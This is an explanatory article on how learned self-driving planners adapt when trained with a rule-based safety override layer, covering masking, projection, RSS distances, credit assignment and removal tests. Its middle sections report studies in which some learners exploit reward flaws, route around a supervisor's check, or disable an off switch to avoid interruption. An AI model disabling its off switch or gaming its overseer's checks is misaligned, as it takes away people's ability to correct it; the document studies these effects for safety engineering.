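# How learned driving planners adapt to a safety override layer

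## The planner, the override layer and the ways to connect them

The planner of a self-driving vehicle takes a description of the surrounding traffic and proposes what the vehicle should do next. The proposal can be an acceleration and a steering angle, or a trajectory for the next few seconds. In many current designs, the planner is a neural network that learned to drive from data. Nobody can yet inspect a large network of this kind and prove that all its proposals are safe, so engineers often place a rule-based override layer beneath it, which checks each proposal and replaces those that break its rules. Papers also call this layer a shield, a safety filter or a safeguard.

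The proposed action is what the planner proposes, and the executed action is what the vehicle does after the override layer has acted. An intervention is a single change by the layer to the proposed action. The safety envelope is the set of situations and actions that the layer's rules allow.

If the override layer runs while the planner is learning, the planner's driving can come to depend on it. The planner may leave the braking to the layer, settle at the smallest gap the rules permit, or learn to avoid situations in which the layer acts. The outcome depends on how the planner learns, what the layer does with an unsafe proposal, and when during development engineers connect the two.

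### How a planner learns to drive

Imitation is the more common way to train a planner. Engineers record human driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the human did in the same situation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method from early networks that mapped a camera image to a steering command up to recent ones that output waypoints, full trajectories or a probability distribution over trajectories. The best-known weakness of imitation is distribution shift. A small error takes the car into a situation that human drivers rarely got into, so the training data hold few examples of it and the next error tends to be larger. In plain imitation training, a program compares the network's output with a recording. The network never drives, so training does not account for what its output would have caused on the road.

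In reinforcement learning, the planner learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each time step, it receives a *state*, such as the car's speed and the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, and chooses an *action*, such as accelerating at 1 m/s². The simulator then advances one step and returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that engineers define to be higher for better driving. For example, the reward might be a small positive number for progress along the route and a large negative number for a collision. The rule that links states to actions is the *policy*. It often gives a probability for each action, so the planner can try different actions during training.

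A planner that looked only at the next reward would drive straight at a queue of stopped cars until the last moment. Training therefore aims at the total reward over time. The *value function* of a policy π gives the total that the planner can expect from a state *s* onward if it keeps following that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big]$$

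Here $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over possible outcomes under the policy, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a collision penalty of 100 ten steps ahead counts as about 90 now.

Many training algorithms compare the reward that follows an action with the reward the value function predicted. The difference is the action's *advantage*. The algorithm makes the action more probable in that state if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm of this kind, also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. Wang and Althoff use PPO in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* to train a motorway planner on scenarios from German traffic recordings.

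Guan and colleagues think reinforcement learning is most useful alongside imitation, where it can teach a planner to interact with other traffic and recover from its own mistakes.

### Four kinds of override

**Masking** removes forbidden options before the planner picks one. Suppose a motorway planner has five options: hold speed in the lane, speed up, slow down, change left or change right. If a van is alongside on the left, the layer removes the change to the left, and the planner picks the best of the remaining four. The method suits a short list of options because the layer has to check every one. In their review of reinforcement learning for automated vehicles, Wang and Althoff found that most work uses such finite lists. These lists often require a second, low-level planner to turn "change left" into an actual path, and they sometimes make the driving worse because the options are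 coarse.

**Substitution** lets the planner choose freely but replaces an unsafe choice with a prepared fallback manoeuvre. For example, if the planner proposes to accelerate through a junction and a crossing car makes that unsafe, the layer brakes its own car to a stop at the line. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, show this design as a "doer-checker" pair, in which a checker beneath an AI-based planner tests the proposed action and replaces an unsafe one with a prescribed response. The fallback must itself be safe, and braking is not safe everywhere, since a car that brakes halfway across a junction stops in the path of the cross traffic. Wang and Althoff therefore say in their review that one junction planner has no safety guarantee, because its override assumes that braking always works there.

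**Projection** keeps as much of the proposal as the rules allow. If the planner proposes to accelerate at 1.5 m/s² and the largest safe acceleration is 0.4 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.4 m/s². Wang and Althoff apply the idea to whole trajectories. Their layer computes all the positions that surrounding vehicles could reach while obeying traffic rules, subtracts these from the road space open to the planner's car, and solves

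$$\min_{u}\;\sum_{k}\lVert u_k-u_{\mathrm{RL},k}\rVert^2$$

where $u_{\mathrm{RL},k}$ is the control input that the planner proposed for time step *k* and $u_k$ is the input that the car will execute. The solution has to stay within the remaining space and within the car's physical limits. It also has to end in an *invariably safe set*, a set of states from which some collision-free continuation always exists. Without this last condition a trajectory could be free of collisions for two seconds and finish at full speed a metre behind a stationary lorry. When the problem has no solution, the car follows its previous safe trajectory or an emergency manoeuvre. The guarantee covers what Wang and Althoff call legal safety: it holds as long as the other drivers obey traffic law.

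**Filtering** puts the safety check between a trajectory generator and a learned scorer. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, DriveIRL, built at the self-driving company Motional. A hand-written generator usually produces 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route, with accelerations from braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². A safety filter removes the unsafe candidates, a small neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the best score.

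The network learned its scores by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from human demonstrations so that engineers need not write one by hand. If $r(\tau)$ is the score of candidate trajectory τ, the model gives the human's choice τ* the probability

$$P(\tau^*)=\frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_{\tau}\exp r(\tau)}$$

and training adjusts the scores so that this probability rises across the recorded driving, about 556 hours of it from Las Vegas.

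DriveIRL's filter tests every candidate against the same pessimistic scenario. All other vehicles immediately brake at 3.5 m/s², while the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², with jerk limited to 3.5 m/s³. The filter rejects the candidate if the distance to the vehicle ahead drops below 1.5 m at any point. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and the candidate holds that speed, the starting gap must be at least about 21 m. A candidate that speeds up in the first second needs a larger gap.

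Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the planner with and without the filter on 3,000 scenarios that replayed recorded traffic, which could not react to the car. The filter reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and the tailgating rate from 0.017 to 0.006, but it also slightly lowered the scores for progress and comfort. On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only in zones where the test rules required it. Two takeovers for undesired behaviour in about twenty miles are too few to show that the filter made the difference on the road, so the replayed scenarios are better evidence.

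The position of the check affects how an engineer can count the layer's interventions. Substitution and projection act on a finished proposal, so a log can record both the proposed and the executed action. Masking and filtering remove unsafe options before the learned component chooses, so to tell whether the layer changed the outcome, an engineer has to work out which option would have been chosen without it.

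### The RSS following distance

All four kinds of override need a definition of "unsafe". A widely used one is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly". Each formal rule combines a condition that the car can check from present speeds and positions alone with a *proper response*, a way of driving that avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition still holds (Hasuo, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, 2022).

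For a car that follows another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive it from a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car needs some time to respond, and during that time it may even be accelerating. Then it brakes, more gently than the front car, until it stands still. The distance is safe if the two do not touch:

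$$d_{\min}=\Big[\,v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max,\mathrm{accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max,\mathrm{accel}})^2}{2a_{\min,\mathrm{brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\mathrm{brake}}}\Big]_+$$

The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero. The right-hand column holds values for a worked case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $d_{\min}$ | smallest safe distance from the rear car's front to the front car's rear | to be found |
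| $v_r$ | speed of the rear car, the one under control | 20 m/s |
| $v_f$ | speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| $\rho$ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| $a_{\max,\mathrm{accel}}$ | strongest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| $a_{\min,\mathrm{brake}}$ | braking that the rear car will at least apply afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| $a_{\max,\mathrm{brake}}$ | strongest braking assumed of the front car | 8 m/s² |

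At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car covers 10 m in its half-second response time, plus 0.25 m because it may be accelerating. It is then moving at 21 m/s and needs another 21² / 8, or 55.1 m, to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. The front car stops within 20² / 16, or 25 m. The smallest safe distance is the difference, about 40.4 m, or about two seconds at this speed.

When the actual gap falls below this figure, the situation is dangerous under RSS and the proper response begins. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than 2 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more while the situation stays dangerous. If it stops, it must not set off again while the gap is still too small.

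The braking can be brief. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 38 m, and the front car keeps its speed. The rear car holds its speed through the response time and then brakes at 4 m/s². After an eighth of a second of braking, it has slowed to 19.5 m/s and the required distance has fallen to about 37.5 m. This is less than the gap, so the situation is safe again and the layer can release the brake.

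Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds in this way never hits the car in front. The proof depends on the front car never braking harder than $a_{\max,\mathrm{brake}}$ or rolling backwards. The values chosen for such parameters also determine how defensively the car drives. When several vehicles are nearby, each one places an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and keeping to the lowest limit satisfies them all. An override layer can apply that limit by substitution or by projection, since RSS does not specify how to implement it.

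### Three arrangements of planner and layer

Engineers can connect an override layer to a planner at different stages of development, and the stage determines whether training can adapt one to the other.

The simplest approach is to add the layer after training. The planner learns by imitation, or in a simulator that executes its proposals unchanged, and the layer is first used in the finished vehicle. Sometimes the layer is too slow to run during training. Wang and Althoff report that, in its driving application, an earlier shield by Kochdumper and colleagues ran only at deployment because its set calculations were not efficient enough. Wang and Althoff's own layer also runs during training.

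When the layer is present during training, it processes every action the planner proposes. In state *s*, the planner proposes an action *a*, and the layer applies its rules φ to return the executed action $\bar a=\varphi(s,a)$. The simulator then uses $\bar a$ to compute the next state and the reward. For the learning algorithm, the layer is therefore part of the environment, much like the road surface or the strength of the brakes. If the layer always slows the car at 40 m, the planner learns as though this were how the car normally behaves.

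A layer inside the network brings the two closer still. Here the override is the last computation of the planner's own network, and engineers construct it so that training can differentiate through it. They call this a differentiable safety layer. If θ stands for the network's parameters and *J* for the training objective, the chain rule gives, for a given state,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\bar a}\cdot\frac{\partial\bar a}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}$$

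The middle factor describes how the executed action changes when the proposal changes. Training can use it to adjust the proposal so that the executed action improves. When the layer is outside the network, the algorithm doesn't have this factor and has only the reward that follows the action.

The planner can adapt to the override layer only in arrangements where the layer is part of training. Training changes a network's parameters only in response to a loss or a reward. If the layer influenced neither, the parameters are the same whether or not anyone installs a layer later. The planner may work well or badly with the layer on the road, but it cannot have learned to rely on it.

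Later tuning can undo that separation. Suppose a company adds the layer after training, deploys its cars, and then continues training the planner on their logs. The executed trajectories in those logs include every stop that the layer forced. A planner that imitates them learns the layer's braking as if it were the driver's own. Reinforcement learning from the same logs credits the planner with rewards that the layer helped produce. In both cases the layer influences training through the data, even though no engineer ran it inside the training program. Selection has a similar but weaker effect, because a team that compares planner versions with the layer on will tend to keep those that work well with it.

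DriveIRL applies a safety check to the planner's training data. A human's recorded path rarely matches any of the generated candidates, so Phan-Minh and colleagues used the nearest candidate as the training label, after removing candidates that might be unsafe. Without this removal step, the collision rate in a comparison on 1,000 scenarios rose from 0.001 to 0.036, and the tailgating rate from 0.015 to 0.049. The experiment shows that a safety check can change a planner's driving a great deal without correcting any of its actions during training, but it does not test whether a planner comes to rely on a layer that corrects it.

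### What developers disclose

Several companies now describe checks on the output of their learned planners. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories from the company's generative driving model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo calls the layer AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so, unlike RSS, it is not purely rule-based.

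NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, describes a more conventional division. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end learned driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack". A 2026 NVIDIA post on robotaxis lists deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, as guardrails for AI models. NVIDIA also pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks, according to its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

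Mobileye still includes RSS in its design, and its *Compound AI* (2025) describes RSS as a model of core safety principles "that don't need to be learned". According to Mobileye, its driving policy comes from self-play, in which simulated cars, pedestrians and buses learn by interacting with one another. Two other American developers, PlusAI and GM, use trajectory checks. PlusAI (2026) screens the candidate trajectories of its self-driving trucks for collisions before the truck commits to one, in a sequence similar to DriveIRL's. GM's *Compound AI* describes guardrails that act directly on trajectories to enforce physical limits, drivable space and safety margins.

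These accounts describe the finished vehicle. Waymo reports that it trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation and turns flagged behaviour from its fully autonomous miles into improved examples for further training. It does not disclose whether the validation layer is active in that simulator, or how it treats recorded driving in which the layer rejected a trajectory. NVIDIA, in describing its guardrails, and Mobileye, in describing RSS in *Compound AI*, do not disclose whether the planner trains with the checks running or whether it is penalised when they act. An outsider cannot tell from these publications which of the arrangements the three companies' planners learned under.

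## What a training algorithm learns when its actions are replaced

When an override layer changes a planner's proposed action during training, the training algorithm has to assign the resulting reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. It also has to estimate the reward from later steps, in which the layer may act again. Algorithms differ in how they do both, so two planners trained with the same layer can learn opposite behaviors.

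### Interruptions by a human operator

Early work on the problem dealt with interruptions by human operators. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, and the robot gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot does better by staying inside, although its designers wanted it to go out.

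Orseau and Armstrong look for algorithms that learn the original task as if nobody would ever interrupt again. They compare two that estimate an *action value* Q(*s*, *a*), the total discounted reward the learner can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, both algorithms move Q(*s*, *a*) towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the value of an action in the next state *s′*. Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in *s′*, while Sarsa uses the action the learner actually takes next. If an operator forces that next action, Sarsa uses the forced action's value in its target, but Q-learning still uses the highest value.

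In a two-state example with γ at 0.5, one course of action earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2, and another earns 0.9, for a total of 1.8. The first course passes through a state where an operator can interrupt the learner, which then gets no reward for that step. If the operator interrupts there at least half the time, the first course is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns the second, while Q-learning still learns the first. Orseau and Armstrong also give a corrected version, Safe Sarsa, which draws the next action in its target from the learner's own policy even when the operator has forced a different one.

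### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any process that changes actions. To the usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, Langlois and Everitt add a function $P_A(\bar a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that the environment executes action $\bar a$ in state *s* when the learner's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. For an override layer φ that turns each proposal *a* into an executed action φ(*s*, *a*), the function is

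$$P_A(\bar a\mid\pi,s)=\sum_{a:\;\varphi(s,a)=\bar a}\pi(a\mid s)$$

Suppose a planner proposes to hold its speed with probability 0.7 and brake with probability 0.3, and the layer replaces holding speed with braking. The car then brakes with probability 1. The model also applies to damaged motors and to overseers who inspect the learner's whole policy before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt show that several definitions of the best policy, which are equivalent in an ordinary decision process, are no longer equivalent once something modifies the actions.

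Direct reward maximisation selects the policy that collects the most reward in practice. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants of a policy and build on those that score well. Each score includes the effects of the overrides, so the policy adapts to them fully.

Bellman optimality defines the best policy through an equation for the action values:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

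Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for executing *a* in *s*, and the average is over the possible next states. Q-learning solves this equation. Because the function $P_A$ does not appear in it, the solution is the best policy for a world without overrides, even if the learner has only trained with them.

Policy-value methods replace the maximum with the value of one particular next action. If that action comes from the planner's own policy, the solution again ignores the overrides. Langlois and Everitt call this version Virtual Sarsa, and it corresponds to Safe Sarsa. If the next action is the executed one, as in Empirical Sarsa, the values include the effect of later overrides, but the planner still chooses its present action as though the car will execute it. The planner may therefore steer away from situations in which the layer acts, but it does not adjust a proposed action to account for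 how the layer might change it. For some problems, the Empirical Sarsa objective has no solution.

| Objective | Algorithm | Next action in the target | Overrides that the policy accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategy | None, since it scores whole episodes | Present and later |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The one with the highest value | None |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | The planner's own choice | None |
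| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The executed action | Later only |

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a small game. The learner chooses between a real task and a simulated one, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In either task it can do the work or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the work earns 2 in the real task and 0 in the simulated one, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in the real task and 1 in the simulated one. When the learner enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulated one. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner gets a reward of −3.

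Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw in its reward, so the supervisor stopped them almost every time. Calculated from the rules of the game, this policy's average reward is −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulated task and exploited the flaw there, which averages 0.6. The evolution strategy did the work in the simulated task and exploited the flaw in the real one, which averages 2.7. Doing the work in both tasks would average 1.8. Langlois and Everitt consider the policies with the lowest reward arguably the most preferable, because the supervisor can learn from their failures that the reward has a flaw.

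Ignoring modifications is not always desirable. In a second game, an operator may stop the learner on its way to a goal unless the learner first disables an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In a third game, a bottle of whisky earns a small reward but makes most later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two algorithms avoided it.

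These results for Q-learning hold when the algorithm records the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that if it records the proposed action instead, the override becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to account for it. This is possible whenever the modification depends only on the state and the proposed action, as it does in an ordinary override layer. An engineer can therefore change how a planner responds to the layer by changing only which action the algorithm records.

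### Actions that the layer never lets through

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa converge to the solutions of their equations under certain conditions. The algorithm must store a separate value for each of a finite number of state-action pairs, and rewards must stay within fixed bounds. The learning rates α must shrink so that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. Both forms of Sarsa must gradually stop exploring, and a solution must exist for Empirical Sarsa. The environment must execute every action in every state infinitely often.

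Learners usually meet this last condition by choosing a random action now and then. With an override layer this may not work, because the layer can replace the random action too. A hard override, which blocks every unsafe proposal, breaks the condition by design. If the algorithm credits executed actions, a blocked action keeps its initial value. The convergence theorem then does not apply, so it cannot be used to prove that Q-learning ignores overrides.

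A neural network does not store a separate value for each action, so it estimates the value of a blocked action by generalising from actions that the car did execute. The estimate can be too high or too low. For example, if stronger acceleration has always earned more reward inside the safety envelope, the network may predict that it also earns more outside.

Orseau and Armstrong avoid the difficulty by making interruptions random. An interruption that would otherwise be certain takes effect with probability θ, which rises towards 1 during training. One schedule that satisfies their proof is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* at 1, about 7% of interruptions still fail to take effect after a million steps. An engineer can accept this in a simulator, where a collision wastes only computing time, but not in a car on a public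 road.

### Braking for a queue

A single decision shows why the recorded action matters. A car approaches a queue of stopped traffic, and its planner can propose to brake early or to keep its speed. Braking early earns a reward of 2. If the planner proposes to keep its speed, the override layer brakes hard at the last safe moment. This earns 3 because the car arrives sooner and the reward does not count discomfort. Without the layer, keeping speed ends in a collision and earns −100.

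First suppose that the algorithm credits the reward to the *proposed* action. Braking early gets a value of 2 and keeping speed gets a value of 3, so the planner learns to keep its speed. This choice earns more reward as long as the layer is there. The training data contain no collisions, so the planner can't learn from them that the same proposal would bring a penalty of 100 without the layer.

If the algorithm instead credits the *executed* action, then each time the planner proposes to keep its speed, the algorithm records late hard braking and gives that manoeuvre a value of 3. This value does not affect the planner's choice if the planner cannot propose late hard braking itself. Braking early still gets 2, and the value of keeping speed is never updated. The planner learns to brake early if keeping speed started at 0, but if it started at 10, the planner proposes it for ever, because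 no experience corrects that value. Crediting executed actions therefore does not by itself produce a planner that is safe without the override layer.

The outcome changes if the layer sometimes fails in training. Let *p* be the probability that it lets the car run into the queue. With credit to the proposed action, keeping speed has an average reward of

$$3(1-p)-100p=3-103p$$

This is more than 2 as long as *p* is below 1/103, or about 1%. The planner would learn to brake early if the layer failed once in fifty approaches, but not if it failed once in a thousand. In this example, the planner depends more on the layer when the layer is more reliable. The failure rate matters much less if the algorithm credits the executed action. In the version of Q-learning that Langlois and Everitt analyse, the first collision sets the value of keeping speed to −100.

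PPO and related policy-gradient algorithms normally credit the proposed action. If the planner in the example picks each proposal half the time, its expected reward is 2.5. Keeping speed then has an advantage of +0.5 and braking early has an advantage of −0.5, so the next update makes keeping speed more likely.

The choice of label makes no difference for some of these algorithms. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove that algorithms such as A2C, a close relative of PPO, make identical updates whether the layer is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Their proof does not cover PPO itself. A2C's value function takes only the state as input, so A2C computes the same advantage under either label, and the planner adapts to the layer in both cases. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search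 directly for a policy can be made to ignore interruptions.

### When a filtered planner matches the best safe policy

A planner that keeps its speed towards a queue earns the highest reward available when the override layer stops the car safely. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. It addresses a common worry that a safety filter, the paper's term for an override layer, limits how well a planner can learn to perform.

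Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter. The designer defines a set of failure states, such as collisions. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which the car can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in Ω*. A perfect filter always returns a safe action and is least-restrictive, meaning that it changes a proposed action only when that action could take the car out of Ω*.

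The proof compares two problems. In one, the planner may propose anything and the filter φ processes each proposal. In the other, there is no filter and the planner may choose only from the safe actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$. For any estimate *V* of the value of later states,

$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Big\{r(s,\varphi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,\varphi(s,a)\big]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}$$

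where sup can be read as "the highest value over". The two sides are equal because the filter can return every safe action and nothing else. Repeated application of either side to any starting estimate leads to a single value function, so the two problems have the same optimal value in every state of Ω*. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered problem is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided that the same filter runs when the planner is in use.

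The theorem also guarantees that training never leaves Ω* and any algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one. The usual exploration requirements now apply to proposed actions, and the planner can propose each one as often as needed because the filter makes it harmless. Crediting the proposed action therefore removes the problem of untried actions, but the planner does not learn what those actions would do without the filter.

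Several assumptions support the result:

- every training episode starts inside Ω*;
- the rewards are bounded;
- the environment's behaviour and the rewards do not change over time;
- a perfect filter exists, and it does not change over time either.

In the queue example, suppose the planner can also propose late hard braking. The best safe policy proposes this and earns 3. A planner that proposes keeping its speed also earns 3 after the filter acts, so it satisfies the theorem exactly. The guarantee applies to the planner and filter together, and testing the planner alone would give a very different result.

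Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a small wheeled robot had to reach a fixed goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. They compared two filters. The rollout-based filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the robot could reach a known safe state, such as standing still. The value-based filter used a neural network to estimate whether the situation was safe. They also tested an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended at the first violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method that limits expected violations.

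With the rollout-based filter, the robot committed no violations in either task across five training runs with different random seeds. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method. Both filtered planners matched or exceeded the final reward of the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the planner with the rollout-based filter learned substantially faster and earned clearly more reward than the others, probably because the filter kept it from wasting training time running into the wall.

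The experiments support the claim that a good filter need not lower performance, but they are a weaker test of the theorem because neither filter was perfect. The rollout-based filter is safe in these tasks, but Oh and colleagues did not show that it allows every safe action. The zero also covers only the planner's training, which lasted 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task, and not the two million steps used to train the fallback policy behind the filters. The pillars and walls were also stationary, unlike other road users.

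### Why an RSS layer falls outside the theorem

A layer based on RSS is stricter than a perfect filter. The 40.4 m gap in the earlier worked case assumes that the rear car will brake at only 4 m/s². If its brakes can deliver 8 m/s², the same formula gives a gap of 12.8 m. At a gap of 30 m, the RSS layer therefore requires a response. A perfect filter would not intervene yet, because the car could hold its speed a little longer and still avoid a collision even if the front car braked as hard as the model allows.

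Most practical layers share this property. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a safety check must never approve an unsafe action, but may reject safe actions that it cannot verify. They add that in practice designers often settle for legal safety. The assumptions RSS makes about the front car are a similar concession. Oh and colleagues require a failure probability of exactly zero, so RSS would not have their first property either if the front car could brake harder than RSS assumes.

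The RSS layer's output also depends on when the danger began, because RSS allows the rear car a response time before it must brake. The theorem requires the layer to be a fixed function of state and proposal, and it is one only if the state includes the time since the danger began.

Part of the proof also applies to a stricter layer that blocks some safe actions. The equality still holds when the set of actions the layer allows replaces the set of all safe actions, provided that the layer always returns an allowed action and leaves allowed actions unchanged. A planner that trains with such a layer can therefore reach the best driving possible inside the safety envelope. How far this falls short of the best safe driving depends on how much safe driving the envelope excludes.

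### Why reward does not fix the number of interventions

When the reward and the next state depend only on the executed action, the value of a proposal under any policy π is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,\varphi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\mid s,\varphi(s,a)\big]$$

The proposal *a* appears only inside φ(*s*, *a*), so two proposals that the layer maps to the same executed action have the same value. Markgraf and colleagues call this mapping *action aliasing* and prove the equality for projection, but the argument also works for substitution.

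In the earlier projection example, where the safe limit is 0.4 m/s², proposals of 0.4, 1.5 and 3 m/s² all lead to the same acceleration, reward and future, although the layer intervenes only on the last two. The same tie occurs in the queue example. A planner that proposes late hard braking and one that proposes to keep its speed both earn a reward of 3, even though the layer always overrides the second and never the first. An engineer cannot tell from reward alone which of the two planners training will produce.

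The tie arises only in some states. Under projection, several proposals lead to the same executed action only when that action lies on the edge of the safety envelope. If the best action lies inside the envelope, only one proposal produces it, and the layer does not change that proposal. Under substitution, the tie arises only when the fallback manoeuvre is itself the best action. The number of interventions is therefore most uncertain for planners whose reward favours driving at the edge, such as a reward for speed with no penalty for hard braking.

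Training can also leave a planner outside the envelope when the best action lies inside it. Markgraf and colleagues show this with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a network to estimate action values, then adjusted the proposal over 50 steps to increase its estimated value. Without a safety layer, the proposal reached the best action, which was safe. With projection as part of the environment, the proposal never entered the safe set, and even its projected version was not the best safe action. The estimated value was flat in the direction that led back to the safe set, so the updates did not move the proposal that way. Markgraf and colleagues note that errors in the estimate can reduce the problem, because the estimated value is then no longer perfectly flat.

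Random exploration can favour planners that trigger more interventions. Suppose that the safety layer caps acceleration at 0.4 m/s², that the reward rises with acceleration, and that the planner draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². If the mean is 0.4 m/s², half the proposals exceed the limit, and the executed acceleration averages 0.28 m/s² because the layer leaves the lower half unchanged. If the mean is 1.0 m/s², about 98% of proposals exceed the limit, and the executed acceleration averages almost 0.40 m/s². The second planner receives more reward during training even though the layer overrides it nearly every time. A planner that always proposed exactly 0.4 m/s² would receive slightly more reward still and need no interventions, but while the proposals remain random, training pushes their mean further past the limit. To make interventions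 rare, engineers have to change the objective, for instance by subtracting reward for each one.

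## What happens when the override is taken away

A *removal test* shows whether a planner has come to depend on the override layer, which good driving with the layer running does not show. Engineers train the planner with the layer on and then evaluate it with the layer off. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) use this comparison to define a learner as dependent if its success drops significantly without the layer.

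A drop in performance when the layer is removed may not mean that the planner learned to rely on it, because a good layer helps almost any imperfect planner. A fuller test also trains a second planner without the layer and compares the two with the layer off. If the planner trained with the layer does worse, training with the layer caused the difference. The DriveIRL comparison described earlier, with and without its filter, measured only how much the filter helped, because the filter had not corrected the planner's actions during training.

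### A snake game

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, ran the fuller test on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, a shield estimates each corridor's risk of a collision within the next 15 steps. A strict version blocks corridors with a risk above 1%, and a lenient version blocks only those with a risk above 50%.

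The learners trained for 270,000 steps with a neural-network form of Q-learning. They earned 100 for a win and lost 100 for a defeat. Two of them also lost 100 for every action the shield blocked, whether or not they had tried to choose it. Könighofer and colleagues then had each learner play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
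|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

The four learners performed almost equally with the shield on. When it was removed, those that had trained with a shield won 94 to 172 fewer games than the one that had trained without. Luck within 1,000 games cannot explain gaps this large, but luck in training might explain part of them, since the results give only one figure per setting.

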